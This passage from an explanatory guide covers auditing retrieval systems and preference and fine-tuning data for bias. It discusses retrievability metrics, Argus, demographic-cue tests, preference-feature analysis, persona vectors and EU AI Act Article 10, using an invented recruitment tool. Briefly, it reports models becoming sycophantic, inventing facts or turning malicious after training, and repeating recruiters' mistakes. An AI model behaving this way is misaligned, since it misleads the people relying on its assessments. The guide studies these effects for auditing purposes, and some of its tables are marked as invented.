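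A high coefficient may be due to chance when there are few questions. Suppose the screening tool's search picked ten of its 600 chunks at random for each of 60 questions. Every chunk would appear once on average, but about 220 would never appear, and the coefficient would be about 0.52. With 6,000 questions, it would fall to about 0.06. A team should compare its result with a random search of the same size. It should also list the chunks that never appear and their sources, because the coefficient does not show which chunks the search leaves out.

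### When unequal retrieval is right

A search should return some documents more often than others. For example, a handbook page about certificates answers more recruiters' questions than a notice about parking. *T-Retrievability* (Chang, Meng and Ganguly, 2025) allows for this by sorting the questions into topics and calculating a Gini coefficient within each topic. It also replaces the top-k cut-off with the exposure formula that Singh and Joachims used, 1/log(1 + rank), and applies it to the top 100 results.

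They compared five search systems on about 101,000 real questions from the Bing search engine and 8.8 million passages. These are the results for three of them:

| Search system | All questions together | Average within topics | Most unequal topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword search | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.741 |
| SPLADE, which learns how to weight words | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| Mono-T5, which reorders BM25's results | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.712 |

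Of the five systems, SPLADE gave the most equal results when the researchers pooled all the questions, but the least equal results on average within topics. An auditor could reach opposite conclusions about SPLADE depending on which comparison they used.

Some of the topic scores probably rest on a single question, even though the 5,000 topics averaged about 20 questions each. The most equal topic had a coefficient of 0.1843 for all five systems, which is exactly what the formula 1/log(1 + rank) gives for one question's 100 results. The match also suggests that the topic scores leave out documents that no question retrieved, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find. A small team would do better with a few broad topics, many questions in each, and a separate count of chunks that no question retrieves.

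In the screening tool, foreign certificates could be one such topic. Suppose that, over 40 questions about them, the chunk with the rule appears in the top ten results 36 times and the annex with the exception only four times. Answering each question correctly requires both chunks, so relevance does not explain the difference.

### Finding blind spots before anyone asks a question

A new system has no record of users' questions, but a method called Argus estimates in advance which names a search will tend to miss. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues developed it in *With Argus Eyes* (February 2026), using Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and other things.

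The researchers first measured how easily an embedding model finds each thing. For example, a church called St Martin's might be linked to Romanesque architecture. They used the description of Romanesque architecture as the question and had the model rank 800 candidates, which were the church and 799 things not directly linked to Romanesque architecture. The test succeeded if the church ranked in the top 50. They repeated the test with each thing linked to the church as the question, and the church's score is the share of tests that succeeded. A random ranking would succeed about 6% of the time (50/800), and the embedding model Contriever averaged only 11%.

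They then trained a small predictor for each embedding model to estimate this score from the embedding alone. The estimates correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78. To audit a new index, software finds the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. It then adds short Wikipedia descriptions of the flagged names to copies of the document, which go into the index alongside the original. On three benchmarks, this raised search quality by an average of 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

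The benefit of choosing names by risk is less clear. With one embedding model, BGE-M3, Argus flagged 95% of the names in one benchmark. On three tasks from that benchmark, the search scored 10.4 originally and 13.9 with Argus. With descriptions added for every name, it scored 13.3 in one of the paper's tables and 12.6 in another.

Wikipedia also doesn't describe a company's own forms and departments, so the screening tool's developers would have to write some descriptions themselves. A line giving the national equivalent of each foreign certificate might help the search find the annex. Argus would not reveal that the committee's minutes are missing.

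A simpler test needs only a few invented questions and pairs of texts that differ in one surface feature. Goyal and colleagues used such pairs and found a significant preference in 21 of 24 combinations of model and feature before they reworded the questions. The developers could write the certificate rule both as a short notice and as a sentence in the middle of a long annex, and compare the scores.

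### Adding a demographic cue

In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about a person change what a RAG system retrieves and answers. They added each of 21 cues about race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 short texts, which made 2,100 pairs. For every text, the system retrieved four comments from an index of about 140,000 online comments, and one of three small language models then classified the text as positive, negative or neutral.

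The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 28.5% of the pairs. The final judgement changed in 18.0% of pairs with Mistral, 30.2% with Llama 3.2 and 33.0% with Nemotron. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the retrieval step is the main source of the unfairness.

The experiment cannot establish this, because it did not include a run without retrieval or one with fixed documents. It also had no neutral cue for comparison, such as "a person who owns a bicycle", which might have changed just as many results. Racial cues accounted for about half of the changes, which the researchers interpret as greater sensitivity to race, but that share depends on how many of the cues were racial. If ten of the 21 cues were racial and every cue had the same effect, racial cues would still account for 48% of the changes.

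A team that repeats the test can separate the effects of the search from those of the language model. It saves the documents the system retrieves for the original question and for the question with the cue, then runs the model on all four combinations of question and documents. If the answers change when only the documents change, the search is responsible, and if they change when only the question changes, the cue itself is affecting the model. A neutral cue of the same length serves as the control for both comparisons.

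### Swapping one part at a time

The same approach works for other skews. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, ran two language models without retrieval and with three search methods, then compared accuracy across groups of questions, such as those about popular and obscure subjects. Overall, retrieval widened the accuracy gaps between groups. Tikoo also changed only one part of the system when comparing ranking methods, and traced a gender skew to the search.

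Dehghan and McDonald also measured each document's usefulness by giving the model that document alone and recording how much its answer improved. A team can use this test to find documents that reach the top-k but have no effect on the answers.

Suppose the screening tool's developers collect 100 questions about foreign certificates that the company's annex accepts. They count how often the tool wrongly tells a recruiter that the certificate does not count, and then change one part at a time (the results are invented):

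| Version of the system | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Normal system | 70 |
| No documents | 45 |
| The rule and the exception, supplied by hand | 8 |
| Another embedding model | 30 |
| An index with equal numbers of documents for and against foreign certificates | 66 |

The language model answers well when it receives both the rule and the exception, so the model is not the main problem. Switching to another embedding model helps, presumably because it ranks the annex higher. Balancing the index hardly helps, because adding opinions about certificates does not move the annex into the top ten. The developers could put the rule and its exception in the same chunk and run the 100 questions again.

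Swapping one part at a time can miss problems that arise only when parts are combined. For example, a new embedding model might help with long chunks but not short ones. The developers also need to keep the instructions the same in every version, which Kim and colleagues did not do in their test on politics.

The result also depends on the question. If recruiters ask whether the company should accept foreign certificates, only the balanced index would help, because no other change in the table supplies the staff committee's objections.

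## How to audit feedback and fine-tuning data

A skew trained into a model's weights is much harder to remove than a bad prompt, which a team can undo in a minute, so most of the audit should happen before training. The checks that take the least effort come before labelling begins.

### Before labelling

Suppose the logistics company asks 12 recruiters to choose between two draft assessments for each of 3,000 applicants. With every choice, the developers should save the depot, the date, an anonymous ID for the recruiter and the order in which the drafts appeared on screen. They should also keep the exact wording of the instructions and record the model and system prompt used for each draft. These details are hard to reconstruct later.

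Information about annotators' backgrounds can show whose preferences a dataset contains. Movva and colleagues tested whether preferences differed between groups in Community Alignment, a dataset that records annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics. They checked whether a regression in which the effect of an answer's feature could differ between groups fitted significantly better than one in which it affected everyone's choices equally. The preference for lists over paragraphs differed by age, gender and education, and attitudes to traditional, cautious advice differed by country. A company with 12 recruiters could not run this test reliably. If three of them trained abroad, any difference from the other nine might only reflect those three people's habits.

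The developers should then check that the drafts differ on what matters. Instructions to annotators do not ensure this. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, yet the two datasets measure quite different preferences.

A simple count shows how much a dataset could reveal about one feature. If the two drafts differ in whether they discuss a foreign certificate in only 4% of the 3,000 pairs, just 120 pairs contain any information about it. The margin of error on the win rate is then

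1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/120) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a mild dislike from indifference. For jobs that require a certificate, the developers could ask the model for one draft that discusses it and one that does not.

### Finding out what the labels reward

A reward model could learn to predict the recruiters' choices, but its scores would not explain them. Movva and colleagues' method looks for the reasons behind the choices without requiring a list of possible reasons in advance.

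An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. Software then subtracts answer B's numbers from answer A's, which cancels out much of what the answers share. The resulting numbers describe how the answers differ, but none has a readable meaning by itself.

A sparse autoencoder then looks for differences that recur across the dataset. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. This one compresses each difference into 32 scores, then rebuilds it as a sum:

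difference ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a list of 1,536 numbers that the network learns during training and uses for every pair. Each z is a score for one pair. "Sparse" means that most of the scores must be zero, with only about four nonzero scores per pair on average. Because of this limit, the network can rebuild thousands of pairs well only if each d captures a difference that many of them share, such as one answer having a list and the other not. A positive score means answer A has more of the feature that d captures, and a negative score means answer B does.

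These two steps use no labels, so a team can run them on sample drafts before paying anyone to choose between them.

Next, to name each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high scores and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model, given only that description, marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its scores. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The mean correlation across all 32 was only 0.33, so a description is best used as a reason to read the pairs themselves.

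The last step is a regression for each feature:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general tendency to choose the first answer. Without the term γℓ, the estimated effect of a feature that is common in long answers would include the effect of their length. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward gap split into a part for the feature and a part for length.

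In Community Alignment, β for writing in paragraphs is −0.37. Raising this feature by one standard deviation multiplies an answer's odds of winning by exp(−0.37), or 0.69, which lowers a 50% chance of winning to 41%. Because the dataset has annotator IDs, the researchers could estimate how much β varies from person to person. The standard deviation across annotators was 0.42, almost twice that for any other feature. If the individual values are normally distributed, about 19% of annotators have a positive β and prefer paragraphs, close to the researchers' own estimate of 18%.

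### How much the method explains

Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that the method gives a higher score to a pair that answer A won than to one that answer B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the readable features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. On LMArena, the features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they captured only 30%. An auditor who found nothing alarming among the 32 features of HH-RLHF could still have missed a problem, because those features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from the labels. This may be partly because the method uses only the answers, while some preferences depend on the prompt. The method also cannot measure whether an answer is correct.

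The features seem to match reasons people recognise. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Once auditors have found an unwanted preference, they can use the scores to find the pairs responsible for it. Movva and colleagues used the scores to choose 1,000 LMArena pairs and reversed their labels. This raised a reward model's safety score by 37 percentage points without significantly changing its accuracy on other abilities, including maths and following instructions.

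The same correction also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. The scores of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. If a team uses its feedback both to train models and to choose between them, bias in that feedback can therefore distort both the training and the choice.

Reversing labels replaces the annotators' judgement with the auditors'. Suppose an audit finds that drafts lose more comparisons when they ask the recruiter to check a foreign certificate. The recruiters may distrust such certificates or dislike the extra work, or the drafts may raise the matter where it is irrelevant. Each cause needs a different correction, so the developers would have to read the pairs and talk to the recruiters to choose the right one.

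### Turning preferences into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) describes a method that suits smaller datasets. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second or "not relevant". The software discards principles that do not improve the predictions or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong ones. The highest-ranked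 principles form the constitution. To test it, the researchers have a model label new pairs using only the constitution, and count how often its labels match the original ones.

The method often recovered rules that the researchers had planted in sets of only 30 pairs, such as a preference for lemon ice cream over raspberry. In a harder test, they reversed every label in a set of human preferences. When GPT-4o was asked for the better answer without a constitution, it agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs.

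GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so an audit's result depends on the model that applies the principles. If the model cannot apply an unpleasant principle, that principle will look like a poor explanation of the labels even if it is the true one.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the ten strongest preferences each found. Of their method's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena and tended to be general, such as a preference for direct answers with specifics. On one safety dataset, however, more principles than features remained significant when the researchers tested both together. A team with a few hundred labels could start with written principles, which recruiters can read and dispute, and add the autoencoder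 once it has thousands.

### Screening answers for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning data contain one answer per prompt, so there is no choice between answers to explain. Instead, an auditor has to predict how the answers will change the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to do this using activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text.

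The developer describes a trait, such as sycophancy, in words. Software generates one set of prompts that encourage the trait and another that discourage it, and records the model's activations as it answers. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. To check that v controls the trait, the researchers added it to the activations while the model was writing, and the sycophancy vector did make the model flatter users.

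The researchers then used v to compare each answer in the training data with the answer that the untrained model gives to the same prompt:

projection difference = average of (v · a_data − v · a_own)

The terms a_data and a_own are the average activations for the dataset's answer and the model's own answer, and v has a length of 1. The formula subtracts a_own because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it already does. Suppose one dataset's answers average 2.4 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 2.3. The difference is 0.1, so training should change the model little. A second dataset's answers average 1.9, but the model's own answers to those prompts average 0.6, a difference of 1.3. The second dataset is more dangerous even though its answers score lower for sycophancy.

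Anthropic tested the projection difference on two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers built datasets that induce bad traits, some in unexpected ways. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts and to express malice. The projection difference, computed before training, correlated strongly with how much of each trait the models showed afterwards.

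They also tested the method on a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the samples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. This held even after a language model removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples would look harmless to most readers. Requests for romantic role-play scored high on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions encouraged the model to invent facts.

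A team that finds such a dataset can still use it. The researchers added the unwanted vector to the model's activations during training, which removed the pressure on the weights to move in that direction. The models kept their good behaviour with little or no loss of ability on a general test. Subtracting the vector after training also worked but made the models less capable.

The method requires access to a model's activations, which developers who rent a model through a commercial service usually don't have. It also finds only the traits that someone thinks to describe. The screening tool's developers could try to build a vector for distrust of foreign training, but these experiments covered general traits such as sycophancy, humour and optimism. A narrow prejudice might not have one clear direction.

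In October 2026, Anthropic reported that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so a team also has to test how the trained model behaves.

### After training

Developers who have trained a reward model should test it before they use it. They can take 200 assessments and rewrite each one twice, so that the two rewrites differ in one feature, such as length, praise or a warning about a certificate. Recruiters should judge the same pairs for comparison, as people did in the experiments on counterfactual pairs.

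The size of the reward gap matters as well as its direction. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 would in theory multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 20. Direct preference optimisation does not produce a separate reward model to test, but developers can calculate the implied reward from the probabilities that the model gives each version before and after training.

The next test is to run the model from before training and the model from after it on the same prompts, with the same system prompt and settings. The prompts must not come from the training data. They should include every depot's name, because a skew may appear only when an application mentions one of them, and some questions that have nothing to do with hiring. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

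| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who trained at home: invited | 50% | 49% |
| The same applications, changed to training abroad: invited | 47% | 40% |
| Assessments that repeat a mistake in the recruiter's notes | 12% | 31% |
| Harmful answers to questions unrelated to hiring | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The tool already favoured people who trained at home by 3 points, and training widened the gap to 9. A test of the new model alone would have blamed the training data for all 9 points. To see whether the increase could be chance, write 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, and calculate for each application

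d = (home − abroad) after training − (home − abroad) before training

The average of d is 0.06. If its standard deviation is 0.4 and there are 1,000 applications, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.4/√1,000, or about 0.025, so the increase is probably real.

The third row suggests that the recruiters rewarded agreement with their own notes. Ratings of the new model would not reveal this, as with the GPT-4o update, so someone has to check the assessments against the applications. The last row is reassuring but not conclusive, since finding no harmful answers in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%.

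This comparison shows what training changed but not which records caused the change. To find out, the developers can remove the suspicious records and train again from the same starting model. As a control, they should also train that starting model with the same number of randomly chosen records removed instead.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this work will become a legal duty. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III of the Act lists tools that filter job applications among them. The European Commission's *Article 10* contains the rules on data for such systems, as amended in July 2026. They cover the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. The right-hand column below is not part of the law, but suggests which records from an audit would be relevant:

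| Subject in Article 10 | Record from the audit |
|---|---|
| Design choices and the origin of the data | Which model and system prompt produced the drafts |
| Annotation, labelling and cleaning | Annotator IDs, instructions and any labels the team reversed |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Why the team treats recruiters' choices as a sign of quality |
| Possible biases and measures against them | The features that the labels reward, and the tests after training |
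| Gaps in the data | Features on which the drafts hardly differed |

The duty to look for biases covers those likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It applies especially "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as when recruiters read the tool's recommendations and then rate its assessments. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ...". They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so data from the company's old depots might not be enough for a new one near the border.

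Under paragraph 6 of Article 10, if developing a system does not involve training a model, the rules apply only to its testing data. The Commission's summary describes the requirements as applying to all datasets, but it has no legal force. Article 10 mentions neither few-shot examples nor retrieval indexes. A company that rents a model and adds a prompt and an index could argue that it trains nothing, so only its test applications have to meet the standard. A regulator could reply that the system still depends on a trained model. If the company fine-tunes the model on recruiters' ratings, those ratings become training data and the company's argument no longer applies to them.

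Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the rules on this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended them to companies that merely use a high-risk system and to other AI systems. A company may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. A team that can find a skew by changing names in invented applications would struggle to justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity. A company that does process such data must restrict access to them, keep them from other parties and delete them when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

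The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those listed in Annex III, including recruitment tools, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but most of those standards do not exist yet.

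A system already in use before its deadline must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the logistics company starts using its screening tool in 2027, Article 10 may not apply to the tool for years. It is less clear whether a new set of examples, a rebuilt index or another round of fine-tuning would count as a significant change.
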